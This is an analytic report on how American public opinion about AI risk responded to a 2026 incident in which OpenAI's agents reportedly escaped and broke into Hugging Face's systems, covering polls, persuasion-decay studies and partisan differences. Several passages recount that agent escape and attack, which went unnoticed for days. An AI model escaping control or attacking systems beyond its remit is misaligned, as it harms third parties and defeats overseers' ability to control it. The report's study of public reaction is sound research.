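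AI may be different, though. Most American voters have firm party loyalties, so ads hardly move them, whereas opinions about AI are newer and probably easier to change. Jungherr and colleagues' text about faked videos raised support for halting AI development by 9 points, several times the effect of a typical campaign ad on votes. Where messages have larger effects, the differences between them could be larger too.

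Focus groups are most useful as the first stage of a longer process. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports on research that combined group discussions with survey experiments on a nationally representative sample, involving 8,255 people in all. Engagious' second script would suit such an experiment. One random group could hear the executives' warnings and another the Hugging Face story, with the rest of the script identical, while a control group heard neither.

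## Opinion polls before and after the incidents of 2026

Americans' opinions of AI barely changed between the polls just before the Hugging Face incident and those after it. AI did rise sharply among the issues they want politicians to deal with, but mostly in September and October, when warnings from inside AI companies and an election campaign were also in the news. Polls can capture the effect of weeks of real news, which a short survey experiment cannot. But people aren't randomly assigned to hear the news, so a change in the polls can have many causes.

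### What a fair comparison needs

To measure a change in opinion, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after the event. YouGov (2026) found on May 9–11, 2026 that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast. Three weeks later, 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly. On July 25–27, days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, YouGov's figure was 63%.

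Among people who picked one of the three answers, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 71% in early May, 74% around June 1 and 71% in July. Among all respondents, the share fell by 8 points between early May and July, but those two figures are not directly comparable. YouGov calls the early May question only "similar" to the next one, and its three answers add up to 100%, while those in the two later polls add up to 88% and 89%, probably because the later polls let people say they weren't sure.

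When sorting polls into "before" and "after", the interview dates matter more than the publication date. Pew Research Center published a survey about AI on September 16, in the middle of a wave of alarming news, but it had interviewed people from June 22 to 28 (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). For the Hugging Face incident, "before" means before July 21, when OpenAI took responsibility. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes Reuters reporting that the agent began escaping on July 9 and attacked on July 11. Polls from those days still count as "before", because the public had not yet heard about the incident.

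A change between two polls also has a larger margin of error than either poll alone. If each poll has a margin of 3.3 points, the margin on the change is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points.

How pollsters find respondents matters less for measuring changes in opinion than for measuring opinion at one time. Roser compares only surveys with random samples and leaves out panels that anyone can join, such as YouGov's, because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample. If a panel is always wrong by the same amount, though, the error cancels out when the pollster compares two of its own polls.

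### Polls from both sides of July 21

Three pollsters have published comparable figures from before and after OpenAI's admission. YouGov did so with its question about speed. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and a September poll with the same title repeated the question. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has two series that began in December 2025, one on how many people want more regulation and one on how many put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on.

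| Series | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | 65% (May 29–June 1) | 63% (July 25–27) | −2 |
| Quinnipiac University: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | −2 |
| Navigator Research: want more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) | +6 |
| Navigator Research: AI is a top-five issue | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October) | +14 |

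The first two series show no rise in concern. If all four polls had margins of about 3.3 points, a true rise of more than about 3 points in either series is unlikely. YouGov's July poll came less than a week after OpenAI's admission, so many people may not have heard the news. Quinnipiac's came two months later, after the independent investigators' report, and also showed little change. But its question fits the incident poorly, because someone could be alarmed by AI agents that hack companies and still expect AI to be useful in their own daily life.

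Navigator's figures did rise. If each of its surveys had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the regulation result would be about 4 points, so the increase is probably real. The rise in AI's ranking as an issue is too large to be chance. But even in October, AI was about level with crime and taxes and far behind the cost of living, which 61% put in their top five.

A fifth series, from Reuters and the polling company Ipsos, nearly qualifies. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 39% of Americans said in September that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. The August and September readings both come from after the incident. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) gives 35% for June, probably from the same question, although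 the wording may differ. If the question is the same, the negative share rose by 1 point from June to August and by 3 points from August to September. Either change could be due to chance, but the larger one came well after the incident first made the news.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reports growing concern in a September 18–21 poll. By then Americans had heard many other warnings about AI, which could explain the rise.

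### Where opinion was already heading

A before-and-after comparison can still mislead if opinion was already moving before the event. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the best check on this, because its second survey ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI's admission. A few respondents in the last days could have read Hugging Face's first announcement, but none could have known that OpenAI was involved. The center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, including 1,241 who took part both times.

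The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%. The 95% interval on that change runs from −2 to 7 points, so it could be due to chance. Among people who answered both times, the increase was slightly larger, at 3.4 points, with an interval that just includes zero. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by about 2 points, which could also be due to chance.

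Opinion on data centers, which house the computers that run AI, changed far more. Opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61% in four months. This 12-point rise is twice the increase in support for regulation that Navigator found over ten months. A hacking incident that nobody had heard of cannot have caused the rise in opposition.

General attitudes had also been worsening over a longer period. Quinnipiac's figure for more harm than good was only 44% in April 2025. It rose 11 points in the year before the incident and did not rise after it. A pollster who had asked only in April 2025 and September 2026 would have found a 9-point rise and might well have attributed it to rogue agents. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also describes concern growing over several years. According to Roser, Pew found that Americans who were more concerned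 than excited outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026. Gallup (2026), in a survey from early May, found that attitudes had cooled this year after improving for two years.

According to a 2026 forum post, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36%. But in its own 2025 paper, Seismic described that concern as steady near 60%. A figure near 60% from late 2026 would therefore look like a large rebound by the first account and no change by the second.

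The paper is a better guide than the forum post because it is Seismic's own account, and because a fall of 31 points would be extraordinary when Pew and Quinnipiac were finding more worry about AI in general. A change in the kind of question could easily produce such a gap. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but when asked whether autonomous AI agents or people using AI to do harm concerned them more, only 33% chose the agents. The forum post may have compared answers to two such different questions. Concern could also have fallen after the paper came out, but 36% can't be taken as the level before the incidents unless both figures come from the same question.

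### High levels of concern in the autumn

Many of the most striking figures from the autumn come from questions with no earlier published results, so they show how worried people were but not whether the incidents had made them more worried.

Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a September Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About 17% were almost certain that it could, and 48% agreed that AI was already advanced enough to justify a pause in development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that month that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about 80% thought it very or extremely important for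 the government to keep AI under human control, according to Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument from just before the incidents, in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. This figure and Politico's two-thirds could describe the same opinions, because someone who thinks the chance is one in five might call it moderate but would not call it likely. In YouGov's poll from around June 1, 22% agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence.

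In Quinnipiac's September poll, two months after OpenAI's admission, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents. Travis M.'s participants had also worried most about misuse a year earlier. The incidents have evidently not made agents the greater fear, although the share more worried about agents may have been smaller before July.

### How many people had heard

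No known national poll asked Americans whether they had heard of the Hugging Face incident. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 69% had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Awareness of the incident may have been much lower, since most people in Engagious' August focus groups didn't know about it.

Even a powerful example would be hard to detect in a national poll if few people had heard of it. Suppose 30% of Americans had heard about the break-in, and that it raised support for some policy among them by 9 points, as much as the text on faked campaign videos raised support for a halt. National support would then rise by 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 points, well within the margin of error on a change between two typical polls. More than half the country would have to know about the break-in for such an effect to be detectable. The flat results from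 YouGov and Quinnipiac are therefore evidence against a huge national shift, but they are compatible with experiments in which examples clearly affect the people who read them.

A pollster could learn more by interviewing the same people before and after an incident and asking in the second interview whether they had heard of it. If opinion changed more among those who had heard of it, it would be more likely, though not certain, that the incident caused the change.

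### Whom people blame

In Britain, YouGov told people about AI systems getting into other organizations' computers during internal tests and asked who was most responsible. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the AI. Another 14% blamed the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had entered, while 14% didn't know. Those answers total 99%, so either almost nobody blamed the AI itself or YouGov didn't offer that choice.

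People of all ages blamed the company at about the same rate. People over 65 were somewhat more likely to blame individual staff (21%, compared with 10–14% in other age groups).

Britons also wanted outsiders to enforce the rules. Asked how to prevent such incidents, 64% supported making companies legally liable for damage their AI causes, and 61% supported stricter government regulation of testing. Fewer supported independent audits before deployment (42%) or voluntary industry codes (24%).

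This fits the prediction that real incidents increase support for controlling companies more than they increase fear of the technology. But YouGov has no figures from before the incidents, so Britons may already have favored liability and strict testing rules. The results are also weak evidence about Americans, who may trust regulators less.

### Was the incident a publicity stunt?

Some people called the incident marketing. The strongest form of this claim is that nothing alarming really happened. Platformer's columnist quotes a Bluesky user who called the story "basically a marketing pitch" for OpenAI's models. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls this ridiculous because OpenAI's models hacked one of the company's own partners, OpenAI didn't notice for several days, and law enforcement got involved. Hugging Face also announced the break-in before it knew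 whose agent was responsible, which counts against the idea that the incident was staged.

The weaker version is that the break-in was real and OpenAI presented it to its own advantage. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, thought both companies came out of the announcement looking too good, according to Straight Arrow. OpenAI could show off a frighteningly capable model and still appear responsible. Johannes Klingebiel, who works at a German media research lab, argued that saying the model "went rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the software. This version is much more plausible, but it is not reassuring. Marcus Hutchins, the security expert who called the disclosure a PR announcement, thought the real story was that OpenAI had been reckless in reducing safeguards and failing to monitor its models.

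It is unknown how many people agree with either version. The closest figure is from the Politico poll, in which 26% thought AI leaders were warning about threats to humanity's existence as a marketing stunt. But warnings are easy to make, and fewer people might call an attack on a real company a stunt. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that the warnings arouse suspicion because the companies describe a possible catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed AI up.

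Far more Americans distrust AI companies than believe the companies' warnings are a stunt. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to make the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Many Americans must therefore both distrust these leaders and take the danger seriously.

### Other events of the autumn

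Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, saying that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, lists coverage in Variety, TIME and NBC News, and a September 9 Fox interview in which Coxon warned that self-improving AI could become capable of taking over the world by the end of the decade. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within ten years at more than 10%.

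Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. This expert statement was notable because the people calling for restraint were competing with each other. It reached a large audience, judging by the 69% who followed such news. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slower development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

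Worries about jobs had been growing for longer. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll to 70% in its March 2026 poll. In early June, 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). People who want more regulation may be worried mainly about their jobs.

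Data centers gave people a local reason to care about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed having one in their community, and of those, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. Candidates took up the subject before the November 3 midterm elections, and the Associated Press reported that data centers had become prominent in major races. A voter who kept hearing about AI in campaign ads might well name it as a top issue without having heard of Hugging Face.

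### How much of the rise the incidents explain

Existing trends can explain most of the 6-point rise in support for regulation without the incidents. OpenAI's admission came about seven and a half months into the ten months between Navigator's two surveys. Annenberg found that support rose 2.5 points in about four months, all before the admission, and at that pace it would have risen about 6 points in ten months. The share of people who told Quinnipiac that the government was doing too little about AI rose from 69% to 74% in the eleven months to March 2026, or about 4.5 points per ten months.

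On these estimates, everything that happened after July 21 added between 0 and 1.5 points, or at most about a quarter of the rise. That includes any effect of Coxon, Amodei and the election, as well as the incidents. The calculation is rough, because the pollsters worded their questions differently and the Annenberg increase could be due to chance. If support had been flat until July, later events would explain all 6 points.

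The rise in AI's ranking as an issue is harder to explain without some recent event. AI gained 4 points in the eight months to August and 10 points in the next two. If the July news had a large immediate effect, most of it should have appeared by August. The steep increase began around the time of the September warnings, although it also followed the investigators' reports of August 26. Navigator's October survey provides some evidence that the incidents mattered. When people chose their two greatest concerns about AI, 44% picked safety and security, more than picked jobs and the economy. But that option covered scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity as well as cyberattacks.

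The incidents may also have affected public opinion indirectly, by alarming people inside AI companies whose warnings then alarmed the public. The break-in would then be partly responsible for the effect of the warnings, though no national poll could measure how much. Still, the timing fits poorly with the idea that examples persuade people when expert statements don't. AI gained more as a political issue in the weeks after insiders spoke out than in the weeks after the break-in became news, even though the break-in was more concrete.

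## How long the effects last

Nobody knows how long a message about AI risk affects people, because researchers have almost always measured the effect within minutes of people receiving it. Experiments on other topics suggest that most of the effect of a single message or conversation disappears within months, sometimes within weeks. A real incident could have a longer effect because people keep hearing about it, but much of the rise in support for stricter gun laws after mass shootings has disappeared within a year.

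### Follow-ups in research on AI risk

No known experiment has shown people an example, an argument or an expert statement about AI risk and then questioned them again days or weeks later. Jungherr and colleagues report only the answers people gave right after reading their text on faked campaign videos. Hoes and Gilardi recruited new people for each of their three studies, so nobody who read about catastrophe in the first answered questions again in a later one. AI Impacts asked for both estimates of the risk within one survey, and Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience just before and after the event.

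The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of extinction risk, tested news articles and videos on 850 people in two rounds. In the first round, which included 500 Americans and Dutch people, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, the Observatory's paper on that round, does not measure how long the increase lasted, but cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If the same happened here, 3.4 percentage points of the increase would remain, though it is unclear for how long. *AI x-risk in the news*, which covers the second round, leaves long-term effects to future research.

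Follow-ups would also help show whether the immediate changes are real. People who read a warning and then give the answer they think the researchers want have little reason to repeat it months later, so a lasting effect is better evidence of persuasion than an immediate one. An effect that fades may still have been real, because people can sincerely change their minds and later return to their earlier views.

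### How quickly persuasion fades on other topics

The best recent evidence on how quickly persuasion fades comes from experiments in which people talked to chatbots about subjects other than AI risk. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a pilot study that tracked people for about nine weeks. In late July 2026, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to tell a random subset that social media is good for mental health and to give the rest a balanced account.

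| Time of survey | Effect on views of social media | Share of first effect |
|---|---|---|
| While the instructions were active | 0.17 SD | 100% |
| 3 weeks later | 0.10 SD | 58% |
| 5 to 8 weeks later | 0.06 to 0.08 SD | 35% to 48% |
| About 9 weeks after the instructions ended | 0.03 SD | 16% |

The last measured effect was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.11 SD, so anything from none to almost two-thirds of the original effect may have remained. The decline is too large to be due to chance. Velez and colleagues did not preregister this pilot, and only 52% to 66% of participants answered each survey.

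Some of what people had learned faded less than the overall effect. The one-sided chatbot reduced agreement that scientists consider social media harmful by 0.19 SD at first, and agreement was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks later. Support for banning children under 16 from social media never changed detectably. If stories about AI have similar effects, people may remember that agents broke into a company long after the story stops affecting which laws they want, if it affects that at all.

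A study with a much longer follow-up found that little of the persuasive effect remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policies by text with either an AI or a human persuader, such as a champion debater or a professional fundraiser. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of them rated the policies again. On a 100-point agreement scale, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The interval around that estimate extends up to 1.9 points, so as much as a quarter of their effect may have remained.

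These conversations were demanding, with a median length of 14 minutes, and the effects of a short text about an AI incident may well fade faster. Effects on behavior can also fade. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did. When the same people had a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect.

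Other experiments have found less decay. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), which had 400 participants, conversations with an AI made people more willing to admit that they might be wrong. The effect was the same size 14 days later, although the margin of error allows for a loss of up to about half. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) followed up with 521 British participants after two weeks and found no statistically significant effects on perceptions of refugees. But the estimated effect of the role-play version was about as large as it had been immediately after the role-play. The study was probably too small to tell whether the effect had faded.

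The most durable effect was on belief in conspiracy theories. Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that tailored conversations with a chatbot reduced belief by an average of 20% among 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), participants wrote down why they believed the theory, and the chatbot then rebutted those particular reasons for about eight minutes. This may explain why the effect lasted, since people who have lost their own reasons for a belief have little reason to return to it. A news story about an AI incident cannot be tailored to each reader's doubts.

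None of these experiments compared examples with arguments. An experiment on free trade and legal markets for kidneys came closer. In it, a chatbot used stories, emotional appeals or one of two kinds of moral reasoning. Most of the changes in opinion remained after a week, but after seven weeks only the stories still had a detectable effect. This fits exemplification theory's prediction about memory but supports it only weakly, because stories could be the only approach with a detectable effect even if the true effects were almost equal.

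### What would remain of a 9-point effect

Jungherr and colleagues' text raised support for halting AI development by 9 percentage points. Suppose that this effect shrinks by the same proportion every week. If a share *s* remains after a time *T*, then the effect remaining after a time *t* is

9 × *s*^(*t*/*T*).

In the social media pilot, *s* was 0.16 and *T* was nine weeks. One month is about 4.35 weeks, so a 9-point effect would shrink to 9 × 0.16^(4.35/9), or about 3.7 points, after a month. For the AI persuaders in the longer study, *s* was 0.14 and *T* was about ten months.

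| Source of the decay rate | After one month | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | 3.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 7.4 points | 5.0 points |

The estimate in the second row is probably too optimistic. It assumes a steady decline, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not survey people between the conversation and the follow-up. If most of the effect faded in the first few weeks, not much more than the final 1.3 points would remain after a month.

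Both rows also assume that a short text fades at the same rate as a conversation, that the share of people who support a policy behaves like an average on a scale, and that nobody hears more about the subject. Neither row accounts for the wide margin of error on the 9 points. The calculation is a rough guide to the possible range, not a forecast.

A useful follow-up would be expensive because it would need a much larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.7 points, researchers would need about 2,900 people in each group to answer the second survey. If 60% returned, each group would have to start with about 4,800 people, compared with 497 in Jungherr and colleagues' study. A follow-up of the original participants would probably not have found a statistically significant effect even if 40% of the original effect had remained.

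Any advantage of examples over arguments would shrink too. If an example beat an argument by 3 points at first and both effects faded at the faster rate, the gap after a month would be 1.2 points. The rate of decay hardly matters for a vote next week, but for campaigners who want to influence a vote several months away, which message people remember matters at least as much as which has the larger immediate effect.

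### Opinion after shootings and a nuclear accident

Polls after other disasters give some idea of how long a real event can affect opinion. In October 2011, 43% of Americans told Gallup that laws on gun sales should be stricter. The figure was 58% in December 2012, days after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. By October 2013 it was 49%, so 6 points of the 15-point rise remained after about ten months.

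The same thing happened almost a decade later. Support for stricter laws was 52% in October 2021 and 66% in June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. By October 2022 it had fallen to 57%, so 5 points of the 14-point rise remained after four months.

In both cases a little over a third of the rise remained, compared with 14% of the AI persuaders' effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. But polls have no control group, and the margin of error on a difference between two of these polls is 5 or 6 points, so the remaining gains could be partly due to chance or other events. The declines came even though the shootings had received enormous coverage and set off national debates about new laws.

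The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident affected opinion very differently in the United States and Japan. Gallup found that 57% of Americans favored nuclear energy both just before the accident and a year later. In Japan, polls by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun found more people against restarting the country's idle reactors than in favor until 2023, when 51% were in favor and 42% against. The Japanese had constant reminders, including evacuated towns and an unfinished clean-up, whereas Americans could easily forget an accident on the other side of the Pacific. For most people, the Hugging Face incident is more like what Fukushima was for Americans, because it did limited damage to a company they had probably never dealt with.

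### Why an AI incident might behave differently

People in an experiment typically read about an incident once, but in real life they may hear about it many times. News of the Hugging Face incident came out in stages, and each new story reminded readers of the earlier ones. Repeated incidents could also add to each other's effects. If a similar incident happened every month, each raised support for a policy by 9 points, and each effect faded at the faster rate above, the total effect would eventually peak at about 15 points after each incident and fall to about 6 points before the next.

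That sum assumes that effects add up, and some evidence suggests they don't. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues instructed a chatbot to argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had changed opinions by only 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for one openly persuasive conversation. They also compared users by how many opportunities to raise the subject their earlier chats suggested. The third with the most opportunities had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

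However, the chatbot's arguments were brief asides, and 40% of users never encountered one. News of a break-in is harder to miss, but it also reaches only part of the public. The effect of an aside may fade within days. It was about 0.10 SD among users who had given the chatbot an opening to make one in the last 24 hours, and 0.06 SD among those who had done so in the last week. Velez and colleagues did not randomly assign these openings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

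Conversations with friends could make an effect last longer by reminding people of the incident, or shorten it if the friends think it was a publicity stunt. Further incidents may persuade people that the first was not a fluke, but people can also get used to bad news. The gun polls suggest that this is not inevitable, since support for stricter laws rose about as much after Uvalde as after Sandy Hook, despite many shootings in between. AI incidents may be different if they keep doing little visible damage, because people might reasonably conclude that such incidents are not very dangerous.

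Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of human extinction has so far risen, from 24% in an earlier survey to 34% in 2026. It tentatively attributes the rise to faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer". If each survey had about 300 respondents, the increase could be between 3 and 17 points. The surveys also measure which dangers come to mind, and people can keep naming a danger long after they stop worrying about it.

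Attitudes to AI can also change over a long period without any single incident. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares a survey of 1,514 people in early 2022 with one of 1,488 people in mid-2023, after chatbots such as ChatGPT had become widely known, and finds that people had become less accepting of AI. Two surveys are not enough to show whether acceptance was still falling or had begun to recover. In the American polls of autumn 2026, AI was still rising as a political issue three months after OpenAI's admission, but new warnings and an election campaign could have hidden any fading of the original effect.

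An experiment could separate the lasting effect of reading about one incident from the effect of a later reminder. A large group would read about one incident, and a month later a random half of them would read about another. Surveying everyone some weeks after that, along with a control group that had read neither account, would show how much of the first effect remained and how much the second account added.

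## Whether Republicans and Democrats respond differently

In 2026 polls, Democrats were usually somewhat more worried about AI than Republicans, and majorities of both parties wanted more regulation. Those polls don't show whether the same message affects both parties equally. Republicans could start out less worried and still react to an incident as strongly as Democrats do. In the most direct experimental test, a text about misuse of AI raised support for halting AI development among Democrats but not clearly among Republicans. However, that text accused a political party of the misuse, which most accounts of AI incidents don't do.

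### Motivated reasoning and parallel persuasion

*Motivated reasoning* is the tendency to look for flaws in unwelcome information and accept welcome information easily. Jungherr and colleagues cite work by John Jost, Dan Kahan and others on the partisan version, in which people explain away their own party's misconduct but react strongly to the same conduct by opponents. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, so this theory predicts that many Republicans will find a reason to dismiss the Hugging Face incident, for example that it was a publicity stunt. In the extreme case, the story would make them less supportive of regulation.

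The political scientist Alexander Coppock defends the opposing prediction, *parallel persuasion*, in the book *Persuasion in Parallel*. On this view, information moves all groups in the same direction by similar amounts, without bringing them into agreement. If 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans support a law, and a message adds 5 points in each party, the gap is still 20 points. A lasting gap in the polls is therefore not evidence against parallel persuasion.

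It takes a very large experiment to tell these predictions apart, because the researcher has to compare two effects that are both uncertain. Suppose a message raises support for a law by 5 points more in one party than in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting that, a study needs about

4 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 3,100

people in each of four groups, a treatment and a control group for each party. That is about 12,500 people in all.

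### Where the parties start

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a survey of the same size from mid-September. The table compares their party figures with those from three other pollsters.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% | 66% |
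| AI Policy Institute, June | More concerned than excited | 61% | 55% | 52% |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Associated Press, October | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | – | About 50% |
| Navigator Research, October | Want more regulation | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Navigator Research, October | More anxious than hopeful | 46% | 39% | 34% |

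Democrats' figures are higher than Republicans' in every row, by 5 to about 25 points. Independents don't always fall between the two parties, and they were the least likely of the three groups to want more regulation.

The partisan gap narrows or reverses for some policies. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans wanted a formal review before release. More Republicans than Democrats supported controls on exporting AI to adversaries (72% to 61%) and national-security testing (65% to 56%).

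The institute calls the differences between the parties negligible, but its survey included only about 340 Republicans, too few to establish that. Judging by the margin of error it gives for the whole sample, the margin for a gap between the parties is about 10 points, so a measured gap of 5 points could really be zero or 15.

Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey on 16 dangers from AI, reported by Travis M. in *What's scaring people about AI?*, also found little difference. Political views did not significantly predict participants' overall concern, but the analysis included three overlapping measures of conservatism, which makes it harder to detect an effect of any one of them. The results for individual dangers are more convincing. More conservative people were slightly less concerned about inequality and discrimination (correlations of −0.22 and −0.16), but the survey found no correlation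 of that size for the other 14 dangers.

Republicans have not always been the less worried party. In June 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 39% of the Republicans in Jungherr and colleagues' control group wanted to halt AI development, compared with 28% of the Democrats. The daily survey *Support for AI Development* (2024) found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Trump won the election. *Support for AI Development* suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party is in power. If so, the parties could switch again after the next presidential election. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found the parties level in their concern at the time, though they still disagreed about regulation.

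### When one party is the villain

Jungherr and colleagues' experiment on party blame, with 4,451 people, is the most direct test of whether Republicans and Democrats respond differently. The table shows how much each text changed the share of people who wanted AI development stopped immediately, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Readers | Control group | Text accuses Republicans | Text accuses Democrats |
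|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 28% | +12 points (6 to 18) | +7 points (1 to 12) |
| Independents | 34% | +4 points (−1 to 10) | +3 points (−3 to 9) |
| Republicans | 39% | 0 points (−6 to 6) | +5 points (−1 to 11) |

Only the two effects on Democrats are statistically significant, which doesn't by itself show that Democrats responded more than Republicans. The researchers analyzed each party separately and report no test of the difference between them.

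The published figures allow a rough test. The text accusing Republicans had an effect 12 points larger on Democrats than on Republicans (interval about 4 to 20), so that difference is very probably real. For the text accusing Democrats, the difference was only 2 points and could easily be chance. Averaged over both texts, the effect was about 7 points larger on Democrats (interval roughly 0 to 14).

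Part of this looks like motivated reasoning. In both parties, the text had a 5-point larger effect when it accused the other party. Neither gap is significant by itself, but the interval for their average is about 1 to 9 points, which excludes zero. The researchers did not preregister this comparison, so it deserves some caution.

The same pattern is clearer in answers about worry. On a 7-point scale, Republicans became 0.43 points more worried about AI in campaigns after reading about Democratic fakes, but only 0.06 points more worried after reading about Republican ones. Democrats became 0.68 points more worried after reading about Democratic fakes and 1.02 points more worried after reading about Republican ones. The two parties' control groups were almost equally worried, so a ceiling effect can't explain the difference between the parties. Republicans also noticed the accusation against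 their own party, since 91% of those who read about Republican fakes correctly named the party afterwards.

One result also suggests a backlash. Participants rated whether rules for AI should focus on safety (1) or innovation (7). After reading about Republican fakes, Democrats moved 0.28 points toward safety, while the appendix reports that Republicans moved 0.27 points toward innovation. But the appendix also lists the Republican result as confirming the prediction that they would favor safety, so either the sign or the claim of confirmation must be a mistake. If the sign is right, the same text moved the parties apart on this question.

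Republicans who reacted this way may have been protecting their party's image, or they may have trusted Republican politicians and reasonably concluded that a technology those politicians use is acceptable. Motivated reasoning and ordinary trust predict the same result here, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

These findings may not fully carry over to an AI that breaks into a company, because neither party is to blame for such an incident and Republicans would have less reason to resist the story. Jungherr and colleagues' earlier text, which accused all parties alike, would be a better guide, but they don't report its 9-point effect on support for a halt separately for each party. In Engagious' focus groups, conservatives who had been unmoved by warnings from AI executives found the Hugging Face story convincing, as liberals did. The samples in the party-blame experiment were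 also not representative of each party, and the researchers collected them before Trump returned to office and took a position on slowing AI.

### Political statements about AI and jobs

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked why AI had not yet divided voters as immigration or trade has. They ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a fictitious politician's statement about how AI and automation would affect the economy. The statement was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and promised policies to match. A control group of 3,304 read no statement.

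In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences in these responses by political ideology, country or knowledge of AI.

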